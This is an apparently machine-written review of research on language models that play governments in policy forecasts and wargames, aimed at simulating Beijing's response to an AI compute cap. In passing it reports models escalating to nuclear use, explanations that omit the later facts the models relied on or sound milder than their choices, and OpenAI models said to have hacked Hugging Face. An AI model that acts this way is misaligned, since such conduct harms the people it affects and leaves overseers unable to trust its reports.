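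The single prompt scored highest in every comparison. On benefit or harm, it scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher than the separate actors, and letting them revise once changed their scores by at most 0.02. On identifying who was affected, the separate actors scored lower than a simple program that compares the wording of policies and actor names; the program scored 0.30.

Le and colleagues think the single prompt does better because the model can compare all the actors at once. That is plausible, but one prompt also asks for an analyst's opinion while the other asks the model to act as a self-interested player, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations. The correct answers came from published expert analyses, most of which presumably take an outsider's view, and this may favor the prompt that asks for an analyst's opinion.

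Role-play also did worse in another test. DeepSeek-V3 played a stakeholder and described how the stakeholder would publicly respond to a policy. A second model then judged from this response whether the policy had helped or harmed the stakeholder. The macro-F1 was 0.43, compared with 0.56 when DeepSeek-V3 answered that question directly. Some of the loss may come from the second model's errors, but inferring Beijing's interests from a simulated press statement relies on the same kind of indirect evidence.

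Role-play looks more accurate when the decision is a routine vote. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), models predicted individual members' votes by adopting their personas. They reached a weighted F1 of 0.793, according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). Weighted F1 gives common answers more influence, so this score is not comparable with PolicyCast's macro-F1. A vote also has far fewer possible answers than a government's response to a new treaty, and a member's party often makes the vote easy to guess.

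### Precedents, profiles and discussion

Examples of earlier policies helped the models more reliably than descriptions of the actors. Le and colleagues gave the models 16 past cases, each stating whether a policy had benefited or harmed an actor. The cases raised macro-F1 in eight of nine combinations of model and arrangement, by up to 0.07. In a separate test, they gave the models richer profiles of what each actor does, wants and fears. The profiles helped GPT-3.5 but cut DeepSeek-V3's score for separate actors from 0.61 to 0.45, perhaps because a list of fears leads a model to predict harm too often. Adding the 16 cases to the profiles raised the score to 0.72.

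A role prompt that lists Beijing's aims is a profile of this kind. The result suggests adding to it a record of how Beijing responded to earlier proposals on arms control and technology, although none of them closely resembles a compute cap.

Training on past cases had a much larger effect. Le and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that failed most of the arithmetic in the AI race audit, on policies from before 2024. In a test with 12 broad categories of actor, it scored 0.62 on predicting who a policy affects and 0.85 on predicting whether it benefits or harms them. The best scores from much larger models without this training were 0.43 and 0.67. Each version ran only once, and six policy titles, such as those of reintroduced bills, appeared in both the training and test data. Even so, a small model trained on relevant examples may forecast better than a larger one given a detailed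 character description.

Discussion among the actors did not consistently improve their predictions. Over 20 rounds on 20 policies, Qwen2.5-72B's macro-F1 fell by 0.09 when actors sent messages to chosen recipients and by 0.04 when everyone read everyone's answers. It held steady in a debate format, but only because the actors changed just 4% of their answers. In a longer test on 151 policies, plain accuracy rose during the first five rounds while macro-F1 stayed flat or fell, because the actors increasingly gave whichever answer was more common. A planner might mistake this convergence for the actors learning from each other.

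The actors in these tests all read the same summary, so they had little to tell each other. Le and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which each actor saw only the clause that applied to it and gave a reason for its answer. Discussion then corrected three of 74 answers and made no correct answers wrong. This is weak evidence that private information makes discussion more useful, especially since the pilot introduced stated reasons at the same time. But real negotiators do know different things, so a simulation of treaty talks should probably give each government some information that the others lack.

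### Whether a bill passes

Forecasting whether a bill will pass is the part of PolicyCast closest to predicting a government's choice. Le and colleagues used 99 bills, of which 38 passed and 61 failed. They scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on passed bills and the accuracy on failed bills, so random guessing scores 0.50.

| Basis for the prediction | Balanced accuracy |
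|---|---|
| Text of the bill | 0.80 |
| Whether it is a US federal bill, and nothing else | 0.86 |
| Text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Discussion among eight actors, then a summary | 0.96 |

A model that read the bill did worse at predicting whether it would pass than the rule "federal bills fail, others pass," which ignores the bill's contents. That rule is hard to beat because Congress enacts very few AI bills (14 of the 558 that Le and colleagues identified). The same would apply to China if Beijing rejects most American proposals. A model playing Beijing would have to predict its decisions better than the rule "Beijing always says no" before the model's reasoning deserved any credit.

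The two highest scores are less impressive than they look. In the eight-actor discussion, 64% of the bills were written or decided before the models finished training, so their training data may have included many of the results. The earlier events came from expert analyses, and for 229 of them the cited analysis was published after the bill's date. Knowing the outcome may have affected which events the analysts mentioned.

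### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department issued what Berkeley Lab, an American research laboratory, called an unprecedented set of export controls on China's semiconductor, advanced computing and supercomputer industries. Le and colleagues used this case in three simulated deliberations of ten rounds each, two with DeepSeek-V3 and one with Qwen2.5-72B. The simulated participants included American and Chinese government and industry actors and the makers of chip-manufacturing tools. The two larger runs added the European Commission, India and Taiwan.

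Each actor had a stance label, such as "expand" for widening the controls. No label changed in any of the three runs, although the actors delivered 1,030 messages in total, counting each recipient separately. In one exchange, the simulated American chipmakers argued that the controls were pushing China to build its own alternatives, and asked for slightly looser limits. The simulated US government's label was still "expand" after ten rounds.

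Qwen2.5-72B's actors reported 13 changes of position, but 12 of these restated "expand", so a reader skimming the transcript for compromise would have seen signs of it that did not exist. The "expand" label may also be too coarse, because a government could grant one exemption and still count as wanting to expand. Anyone simulating treaty talks should record the terms each government accepts, clause by clause, as well as its overall stance.

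The lack of movement is hard to interpret. Real governments seldom reverse a security policy after a few messages from industry, but they do change policy over longer periods. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the latest American rule, the rule restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, so Washington must have relaxed them at some point.

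The deliberations were not forecasts either, because the prompt included later events. DeepSeek-V3's actors cited China's 7-nanometre chip of August 2023 in 24 messages in one run and 33 in the other. The simulated US government used that chip to justify a rule issued ten months before the chip appeared.

The choice of model also affected which actors seemed most important. With the same 13 actors, Qwen2.5-72B's players most often addressed American chipmakers, while DeepSeek-V3's most often addressed the US government. Someone using the simulation to decide whom to lobby would have gotten a different answer from each model.

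Le and colleagues then asked DeepSeek-V3's actors to propose joint actions to each other over six rounds, and counted the coalitions that formed.

| Instructions | Coalitions | Linking US and Chinese actors |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 77 | 0 |
| Running list of proposals hidden | 74 | 3 |
| Asked to include a partner from the opposing bloc | 72 | 37 |

With the default instructions, the simulation seems to show two blocs that cannot cooperate. Adding one request produced 37 coalitions with members from both blocs, 23 of which included both governments. Neither result is evidence about whether real cooperation is likely, since the request largely determined the second outcome and the default wording may have discouraged cooperation just as strongly. The simulation also ran only once with each set of instructions. A role prompt that tells Washington and Beijing to "seek common ground" on a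 compute cap could produce a treaty in the same way.

Two simulated actors could independently choose each other as partners and still get the relationship wrong. In a case about an American programme to give researchers access to computing power, the simulated NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other. The real companies contributed $30 million and $20 million respectively, but they made separate commitments to a government programme that involved six firms.

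### Naming an option and arguing for it

Le and colleagues tested whether a persuasive speech is what leads a simulated actor to accept a proposal, as when a simulated Beijing accepts reciprocal inspections after an American speech. They took 121 cases in which an actor played by DeepSeek-V3 had accepted another actor's proposal, returned the actor to the same point in the simulation and changed only what it was shown next. GPT-4o mini judged whether the actor then took the proposed action, without being told which version the actor had been shown.

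| What the actor saw | Took the action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
| No proposal, repeated as a check | 5.8% |
| The action, named as an available option | 40.5% |
| The full pitch for the action | 35.5% |

Adoption was six times as high with the pitch, and at least as high when the action was merely mentioned. The estimated effect of the argument itself is −5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.8 to +2.5). The argument may therefore have raised adoption slightly or lowered it somewhat, but it cannot explain most of the increase.

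The actors had accepted all 121 proposals in the original run, but barely a third took the action when they saw the full pitch again. In these models, agreeing to a proposal seems to be different from acting on it, so a simulated government's signature on a treaty may be weak evidence that it would later shut down its largest training runs.

The result changes how to interpret any simulated negotiation. Suppose Beijing agrees to reciprocal inspections in 40 of 100 runs after Washington argues for them. To test whether the argument mattered, a planner would need to run the same scenario with the inspections listed in the briefing but no argument, and again with no mention of them. If the listing alone produces 40 agreements, the simulation gives no evidence that Washington's argument persuaded Beijing, though it may still show that inspections are worth proposing. Human negotiators also respond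 to options they had not considered, and a good mediator often supplies them. Le and colleagues had no human players for comparison, so it is unknown whether people would show the same pattern.

The finding also matters for simulations that use menus. Listing every option in every round may lead players to choose a move more often than they would if they had to think of it themselves. In free-text games, the adjudicator can have a similar effect by mentioning a possible move while describing the previous turn.

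### Old models, English texts and known outcomes

The models in these tests are old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2023, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B from 2024. Newer models may follow arguments and play separate roles better, so each effect could be quite a bit larger or smaller today. The replay test is cheap enough to repeat with every new model.

The reference answers are also imperfect. For the 34 types of actor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted them from published analyses. Two people labelled a different sample of 90 cases and agreed on 72% of them. They agreed on 95% of the cases where both chose either "benefit" or "harm", so most of the disagreement was over neutral or uncertain cases. This suggests that people can answer the question fairly consistently, but it does not check the labels that the model extracted.

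Of 1,233 policies that Le and colleagues audited, 1,162 had English source texts and only 23 had Chinese ones. Some of the English texts describe Chinese policies. A good score could therefore reflect knowledge of how English-language sources describe a policy, and those sources may frame it from a Western perspective.

The hardest problem is that a model's training data may already include the outcome it is asked to predict. Le and colleagues removed phrases such as "signed into law" from the summaries, but this does not remove what the model learned in training. GPT-3.5's stated training data ends in September 2021, yet when they asked it six questions about events from 2023 onwards, four of its answers contained terms specific to the outcome. Exposure to the outcomes probably inflates all the scores, so comparisons between two arrangements of the same model are more reliable than the scores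 themselves.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about events after a certain date does not work well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only what was known before 2023. The models still did much better on questions whose answers could have been in their training text than on later ones. The instruction removed 48% of this advantage overall, but only 33% in politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars heavily.

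Harder questions could explain the difference, so the researchers compared two models on the same questions from late 2024, a period that DeepSeek-V3.2's training covered, unlike GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an average squared error of 0.136, against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions whose answers neither could have known. Always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25. Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem, because nearly 99% of the explanations from models trained to reason at length did not mention later facts, even though these models benefited most from the later facts they were supposed to ignore.

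A fair test needs decisions made after the model's training ended. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) ran such a test in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, using the Middle East conflict that began in February 2026. They gave models the news available at 11 moments and asked 42 questions about what would follow. The answers were more reliable on economic and logistical matters than on ambiguous politics among several actors. The models answered as analysts and did not play governments, and a war differs from a treaty negotiation. But a compute cap would also raise both economic and political questions, and a model might estimate fairly well how much computing power China would lose and still misjudge how Beijing would respond.

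A recent American rule on AI allows a test of the same kind. The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and it adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster describes some of the changes as widely expected and others as a surprise. Researchers could have a model trained before November play the Chinese or Malaysian government now, and record its predictions before either government has fully responded. The model would be worth consulting only if it predicted their responses more accurately than a simple guess, such as that China will object and Malaysia will ask for an exemption.

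## Model players compared with human experts in US–China crises

When there is no real decision to check a forecast against, researchers can have people and models play the same game and compare their choices, but few do. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), for example, compares models playing out a dispute over Greenland with records of past crises, and recommends that policy students or experts play the same game in a later version.

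Three studies have compared model players with human experts in crises between the United States and China, and their results differ on whether models or people are more aggressive. Two concern a naval confrontation near Taiwan and are only indirectly relevant to a compute cap. The third, *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, is closer to AI policy because players can cut chip exports to China.

### A misfire in the Taiwan Strait

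In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis. The United States has sent a carrier strike group towards Taiwan, and Chinese militia boats are crowding its ships. The militia fires on an American helicopter flying to a damaged destroyer, but nobody is hurt. Each team plays senior officials of the US National Security Council. The president has told them to protect American lives first, then protect the ships, then avoid escalation.

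The game has two moves. In the first, the team sets the rules for opening fire and decides how to use a new AI system that can choose targets and shoot on its own. Some teams read that the system assesses threats correctly 70–85% of the time, and others read 95–99%. The crew's training also varies. Before the second move, the president switches the system on whatever the team advised, and it kills Chinese fishermen. China then either tries to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan or protests and calls for calm, and the team plans its response. Across the two moves, the team has 21 possible actions and can choose several at once.

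The number of experts differs between versions of the paper by Lamparth and colleagues. The version in conference proceedings has 107 people in 21 teams, while a later version has 214 in 48 teams and mentions the "first 107 human players". The study grew between versions, so 214 is the right number for the final results.

Three models that are now old, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played the same game separately. In each game, one model wrote the discussion among six players, whose backgrounds came from the experts' survey answers, and then chose the team's actions. Each set-up ran for 80 games. In the table, a match means the model and the experts chose an action at rates that did not differ significantly.

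| Version of the study | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 experts | 13 of 21 actions match | 8 of 21 | Not tested |
| 214 experts | 16 of 21 | 10 of 21 | 9 of 21 |

GPT-3.5, the weakest model, matched the experts most often, but this count gives every action the same weight. The share of games in which GPT-3.5 ordered the fleet to fire at Chinese vessels was about 23 percentage points higher than for either of the other models. A planner would care more about the order to fire than about several matches on intelligence gathering.

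All three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless the Chinese shot first. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI system pick targets while a person decided whether to shoot. After the misfire, every model favoured expanding arms production, and GPT-3.5 chose unusually often to call up reserves or start a draft. Payne summarises the study as finding models "significantly more aggressive" than people, but Lamparth and colleagues say only that models "can be more aggressive".

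The two versions also differ on which scenario details affected choices. In the earlier version, with 107 experts, the weapon's stated accuracy changed both models' choices. In the later version it changed neither model's choices, while the crew's training now affected GPT-3.5's. China's conduct affected people and models in both versions. A simulated Beijing might therefore respond reliably to a large change, such as an American threat, but much less reliably to a small change in the wording of an inspection clause.

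### Teams that do not argue

The human experts argued, but each simulated official spoke about once, stated a preference and agreed with the others. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted when they told the model that the players had to reach agreement through discussion. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5, so newer models may well do better still. If the same thing happened in a simulation of Chinese ministries bargaining over inspectors, the model would have written the ministries as agreeing from the start, so their consensus would not be a result of bargaining.

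Even these shallow discussions affected the decisions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts when they chose actions without writing a discussion, and writing one brought them closer to the experts. GPT-4o became more aggressive than the experts as its discussions grew longer. All three models also chose more actions after a discussion, which took them further from human play.

By contrast, Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference in any model's choices when they described every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath. This is surprising because personas strongly changed play in the AI race that Pham and colleagues studied. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, also report that personas made a difference in a game that the CIA and the technology investor In-Q-Tel ran in April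 2025. Six people each had an AI assistant with a character such as "Pacifist" or "Aggressor", and the assistants gave recognisably different advice.

The set-up may explain the contrast. A Snow Globe assistant has one character, while the model in the Taiwan game had to portray six people who held official posts and had orders from the president. The posts and orders may have outweighed the personalities. A researcher who writes "hardliner" into the profile of one Chinese official among six should check whether the word has any effect.

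Adding the president's three priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 about 17 percentage points more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. The model may have put so much weight on protecting American lives, the top priority, that it neglected the others. A model playing Beijing could similarly neglect other aims if its role prompt ranked the security of party rule first.

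Human teams that chose de-escalatory actions in the first move went on to choose aggressive ones in the second move less often than the models did. The rate was 65% for the human teams, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The margins of error are wide, at roughly 8 to 15 percentage points.

### A bolder human committee

A smaller game at George Mason University, adapted from the same Stanford scenario, had a much clearer result. Nine people, most of them former officials, played a committee of deputies in December 2023, and GPT-4 played all nine deputies in a parallel game (Jaffer and Jones, *Artificial Instinct*, 2024). University staff played China against each committee separately, over three turns of about 40 minutes.

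The human committee took more risks from the start. It ordered the navy to reach a stranded destroyer, using lethal force if necessary, while GPT-4 allowed force only if China directly threatened American people or equipment. When China threatened shipping, the committee cited the American tanker escorts of the 1980s and prepared to escort ships through the strait. GPT-4 never proposed escorts. In the last turn, the committee called for sweeping sanctions and warned that China's attack on an American satellite was an act of war. GPT-4 condemned China's actions and recommended more diplomacy.

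China backed down against the human committee, but against GPT-4 it invaded Kinmen and Matsu, two small island groups held by Taiwan. By then, GPT-4 had recommended preparing a rapid military response near those islands, while the human committee had decided not to defend them. The staff playing China had already concluded that the humans were more willing to fight.

This result does not show that firmness deters Beijing. Each committee played only once. Americans played China, and they were not fully separated from the human committee's discussions. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge these problems and warn of mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival thinks as you do.

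GPT-4 was also slow to update its priorities. It still ranked the safety of American personnel first after the destroyer was moving again, while the human committee shifted its focus to keeping the strait open. It also left some questions unanswered, ranking the goals of only four of the nine deputies in the first turn, and the staff chose not to ask again. In a treaty simulation, an outdated priority could do more harm than a missing answer, because a simulated Beijing might keep demanding a concession that Washington had already made.

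### A menu with chip exports on it

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* uses newer models and four teaching simulations from graduate courses at American universities. Each group of students represented a country or organisation. In each round, it chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. Six models received the same briefings and menus.

The agreement figures below cover all the scenarios, including ones about the Arctic, the Middle East and an American wildfire. The last column shows the United States' first economic move in the Taiwan scenario.

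| Player | Agreement with students, round 1 | Round 2 | First US economic move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% | Cut chip technology exports to China by 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% | Press allies to limit trade with China |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% | Press allies to limit trade with China |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% | Sanction Communist Party members |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% | Press allies to limit trade with China |
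| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% | Cut chip technology exports to China by 50% |
| Students | – | – | Sanction Communist Party members |

On chip exports, the models were harsher than the students. The instructors rated sanctions on party members as the mildest economic option, and five of the six models chose something more severe. Neither the students nor any model chose the harshest option, a complete halt to chip exports. The comparison rests on one decision by one group of students, and the severity ratings are the instructors' own. Chinese leaders might object more to sanctions on party officials than to a 10% cut in chip exports.

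Random choices from menus of three to six options would match the students' choices between 17% and 33% of the time, so most models did little or no better than chance in the second round. The researchers suggest that models and people adapt differently as a crisis becomes more complex. A simpler possible explanation is that the models were prompted to answer both rounds at once, so they apparently had to plan a response to events they had not seen. The students heard and discussed the first results before choosing again.

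The study also reports that players escalated between rounds, based on a rise in the average severity of their actions. But the most severe political action on the American menu is a large concession, lifting all trade restrictions on Chinese goods. The rise could therefore reflect bolder threats, bolder offers or both.

The models' explanations were milder than some of their choices. GPT-4o classified stability and de-escalation as the main theme in about a third of the explanations, and openly adversarial arguments were rare. Anyone who read only the explanations would probably overestimate how conciliatory a simulated government was.

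### Why the direction changes

The three studies differ in too many ways for anyone to say whether models are generally more aggressive than people.

| Study | Human players | Models | Length | More confrontational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and colleagues | 214 national security experts | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | Two moves | Depends on the model and its discussion |
| Jaffer and Jones | Nine people, mostly former officials | GPT-4 | Three turns | People |
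| *LLMs as Strategic Actors* | Groups of graduate students | Six newer models | One or two rounds | Models, on chip exports |

The menu of options and the way researchers score it can determine the result. Lamparth and colleagues count "Preserve Status Quo/Deter" as aggressive, and in the second move they count only diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalatory, a classification they admit is subjective. At George Mason, both committees could write their own recommendations, so the humans could propose escorting merchant ships. If they had been given a fixed menu without escorts, the humans might have looked much more like GPT-4.

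Small changes to a prompt can matter just as much. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of an existing wargame in which one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight nations. When they asked each nation to write down ways of reducing the risk before it acted, the average escalation score fell 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's wording is, cut the score by up to 48%. Adding a summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%. Each addition to the prompt was under 50 words long, while the original prompt was about 1,800. No people played this version, but an effect of that size could easily make a model that is more aggressive than human players less aggressive than them.

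The players' goals may matter even more. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, by League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes a border crisis between two simulated nuclear powers. The players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also used free-form moves, while some earlier studies that found frequent escalation used menus, so they can't tell whether the goals or the type of move explains the different results. They propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying only these two features. Adding human teams to that experiment would help to explain why the three US–China studies disagree.

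The results also depend on the model. In the Taiwan Strait study, GPT-4o became more aggressive than the experts under conditions that brought GPT-4 closer to them. At George Mason, the staff asked GPT-4 for recommendations and apparently did not have it write out a debate. Its caution is consistent with how it behaved without a discussion in the Taiwan Strait study.

People described as experts have very different backgrounds. At George Mason, a former Pentagon official for East Asia played the regional military commander, while a former Senate adviser on budgets played the deputy defence secretary. Someone who has worked on Taiwan's defence may know things that a graduate student with a short briefing does not, such as that the small islands are hard to hold. The same play by a model can therefore look too aggressive compared with one group and too cautious compared with another.

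### The category error objection

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to wargames played only by models, even if the models' choices closely match those of human experts. They argue that a wargame exists to study how people reason under pressure, so the players' choices are only part of the data. Researchers also question the players afterwards to learn why someone ignored an intelligence report, or how a team persuaded itself to attack. If models replace the players, the game produces information about models, and Panda and Reddie consider it a category error to treat that as evidence about how people would fight a war.

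Panda and Reddie add an explanation for why models might escalate. Published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts rarely become training text. A model playing Beijing could likewise learn from public denunciations of foreign inspectors but not from any private discussion of acceptable terms.

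Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, makes a broader version of the objection. Cohen doubts that language models will ever play as professionals do in matrix games, which are open-ended wargames where players argue for what their moves would achieve. Cohen argues that people bring grudges against the facilitator and preferences among the other players, and that they forget things. They also play with survival in mind, while a model optimizes its output for a set goal. Cohen also doubts that a model could keep a secret, citing a recent case in which OpenAI models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

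Some of these points are stronger than others. Designers can largely solve the problem of secrecy by giving each simulated government only the information it is supposed to have. A grudge against the facilitator makes a game more human, but players learn nothing about China from it. Models do not face real destruction, but neither do human players. The most serious problem is that models do not forget as people do, so they draw on far more information than any official could remember. Telling a model to forget is unlikely to work, judging by how poorly models ignored later events in the forecasting tests by Li, Wang and colleagues.

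In reply to Panda and Reddie, League and Dawson argue that a wargame can study any decision-maker, including a machine. Governments will increasingly make decisions with the help of AI, so it is useful to know what advice the models would give. If Beijing consulted a model about a compute cap, its answers would matter even if they didn't match what any person privately thought. But League and Dawson agree that games between models reveal much more about models than about how people would fight a war.

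The objection therefore defeats the common inference that the real Chinese government is as likely to reject the cap as a simulated Beijing is, and would do so for the same reasons. Running more simulations does not help, as League and Dawson point out, because they all share the model's biases.

### Models as a source of possible moves

The objection is much weaker when a planner wants a list of responses to consider. If a model suggests that Beijing might accept inspections in exchange for access to advanced chips, the planner can judge that idea on its merits. Panda and Reddie themselves recommend using models to help human players think through an adversary's likely responses, and they say that none of their recommended uses requires a model to simulate human strategic judgement. That is true for listing possible responses, but choosing the likely ones requires some judgement about the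 adversary.

There is modest evidence that such lists are useful. At George Mason, GPT-4 recommended evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human committee had considered. The players said afterwards they would often have adopted such ideas if someone had suggested them. In the CIA and In-Q-Tel game, three-quarters of participants told Brennan and colleagues that their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Probably only four of the six players answered this question, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number.

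All these suggestions were for the players' own side. Nobody tested whether the models could anticipate a real adversary's moves that human experts had missed. A model can also keep returning to one familiar move. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, League and Dawson found that France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. For a compute cap, a planner could collect suggestions from several models and several prompt wordings, then ask specialists on China to add what was missing. The planner should not decide how seriously to take a response by how often it appears in the runs.

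### Americans playing American officials

None of the three studies compares a simulated Chinese government with Chinese players. The experts in the study by Lamparth and colleagues had a range of nationalities, but the sample leaned towards an American perspective. They all played American officials, and China's actions were scripted. At George Mason, people played China and GPT-4 played only the United States. Some groups in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* represented China, but their members were students at American universities. The study reports agreement by scenario, with no separate figure for China. Even perfect agreement with these players would be poor evidence about Beijing, since models and players may share an American idea of China.

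A better comparison would use the compute cap itself. Chinese scholars and former officials would play Beijing in some games, American specialists would do so in others, and models would play the same role with the same briefing. If the models' choices were closer to the Americans' than to the Chinese players', that would be direct evidence of Western framing. Former officials might repeat Beijing's public position in front of foreign researchers, so the organisers would need to let them play privately and publish only anonymous results.

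## Expert verdicts on a simulated adversary

When nobody from the portrayed government will join a game, organisers can ask people who have studied that government whether the model's decisions look right. The National Security Institute at George Mason University did this in November 2025, when a language model played Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries. This game was separate from NATO's own first AI-enabled wargame experiment, which took place the same month and is described in the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025).

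The game was about an Arctic standoff, so it is poor evidence of what any government would accept in an AI treaty. But specialists would probably judge a simulated Chinese government in much the same way and miss the same things.

### A drilling platform near Svalbard

In the scenario, Russia has anchored a drilling platform near the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard, escorted by ships of its Northern Fleet. The platform is inside Norway's exclusive economic zone, where Norway controls the natural resources. The allies must decide whether it is civilian infrastructure, a commercial venture or a military encroachment. Both sides are deliberately given incomplete information.

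The institute used an off-the-shelf model that it calls ChatGPT 4.0, already well behind the newest models at the time. The role prompt gave numerical weights to Russian institutions. Putin's regime had the largest weight, and the other institutions included the defence ministry, the foreign ministry and two intelligence services. The weights could change during play. For example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's rose by the same amount if diplomatic backlash grew. The prompt also penalised escalation, using the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

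Both sides made opening moves at the same time and then reacted to each other, for five turns. Each turn, the allied countries first submitted individual recommendations and then had thirty minutes to reach a majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, though its members could still act alone. The model produced a single Russian decision each turn, with a short rationale and one line from each institution. A gamemaster checked these decisions for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

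### Norway tries to board

At one point Norway tried to board the platform and inspect it. The model responded with five actions:

- armed Russian coast guard vessels to block the approach
- a formal protest to the UN Security Council
- an immediate ban on exports of Arctic crude oil
- staged media footage that presented the boarding as aggression
- underwater operations that Russia could deny, to discourage another attempt.

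Some allies wanted to keep pressing, while others urged restraint because they feared losing the public argument. The institute counts this split as a success because a good human red team (the players who take the adversary's side) would also look for moves that divide an alliance.

A dispute over a compute cap could begin in the same way, with inspectors at the gate of a data centre. A simulated Chinese government might send guards, protest to the UN, restrict mineral exports and release footage of pushy foreigners. The simulated Russian response is easy to adapt to China, which is a reason to be cautious about it. Apart from the oil, little in it is specific to Russia, and the model might have produced something similar for any large state in a dispute with the West.

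In another move, the model declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" and cited the 1974 SOLAS convention, a treaty on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty does not provide for such zones. The institute lists the citation among the model's errors, but it also praises the model for what is apparently the same move, inventing a legal framework that forced the allies to debate how to answer it. Russia might well make a bad legal argument on purpose, but the model may simply have got the treaty wrong. The organisers could have checked by asking the model in a separate conversation what SOLAS allows.

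Another mistake is harder to defend as a bluff. In the first turn, the model offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. The gamemaster reviewed the offer and did not stop it.

### Too rational for the Kremlin

The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia assessed the model's play after the game. They found that it applied pressure coherently from turn to turn and that its use of ambiguity was realistic. For example, it sent underwater drones to map weak points in seabed cables and justified its armed ships as protection for civilian research.

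The experts' main complaint was that the simulated Russia was too rational. It made no direct nuclear threats and did nothing disproportionate. Its leader never approached another head of state privately or sent the kind of provocative personal signal that reviewers associate with Putin. One expert said that people don't always connect the words "logical" and "measured" with the Kremlin. Another described Russia's approach to escalation as a repeated game of chicken, which the model hardly played.

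Its institutions also worked too smoothly. Every turn, it made a tidy set of military, economic and diplomatic moves, with no sign of the supply problems, corruption and misleading internal reports that often hamper real Russian operations.

Some participants thought the model kept up its pressure regardless of what NATO did. Yet the institute also credits it with shifting between military, economic and legal tools in response to NATO's moves. Both can be true if NATO's moves changed which tools the model used but not how hard it pressed. In a treaty simulation, the same fault would hide the effect of any concession.

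Restraint alone does not prove that the model's portrayal of Russia was wrong, since language models are apparently not alone in producing a measured Russia. In another wargame about Svalbard, described in Small Wars Journal (2026), the red team playing Russia also tried to divide NATO while staying below the threshold for a collective military response. However, that game was designed to study hybrid attacks short of war, which encouraged such play.

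The reviewers also objected that the model did not explain its decisions well enough. The organisers need to know whether a move has a purpose, even though a real adversary would not explain its moves. At one point the model proposed a UN-hosted conference on the Arctic environment, which seemed to serve no Russian aim. The institute suggests logging the options the model considered and rejected. Organisers could use such a log to spot moves without a purpose, but, as with the private reasoning that Payne collected, the stated reason may not be what produced the choice.

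### Separating the prompt from the training

The National Security Institute offers two explanations for the model's caution. One is that the prompt penalised escalation, and the other is that models trained on a broad range of writing tend to give reasoned, consensus-style answers. A single game with one model and one prompt cannot show how much each contributed.

If the penalty is responsible for the model's lack of aggression, removing it might also remove what the reviewers liked. The institute thinks the weighting encouraged the model to apply pressure short of war, which the reviewers found realistic. The prompt also left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which may explain some of the missing aggression.

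There is some evidence for each explanation. In the wargame that Elbaum and Panter reran, an instruction to plan how to balance objectives against unwanted reactions from adversaries cut the average escalation score by 28%. This instruction resembles the institute's penalty. When the instruction asked specifically about de-escalation, the small model they used stopped taking nuclear actions. A few words in a prompt can therefore be enough to make a model playing Russia never mention its nuclear weapons.

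Elbaum and Panter also cite an earlier study of five models in which GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only one not trained with human feedback, where people reward the answers they prefer. This suggests that such training makes models more cautious, but only one model in the study lacked it.

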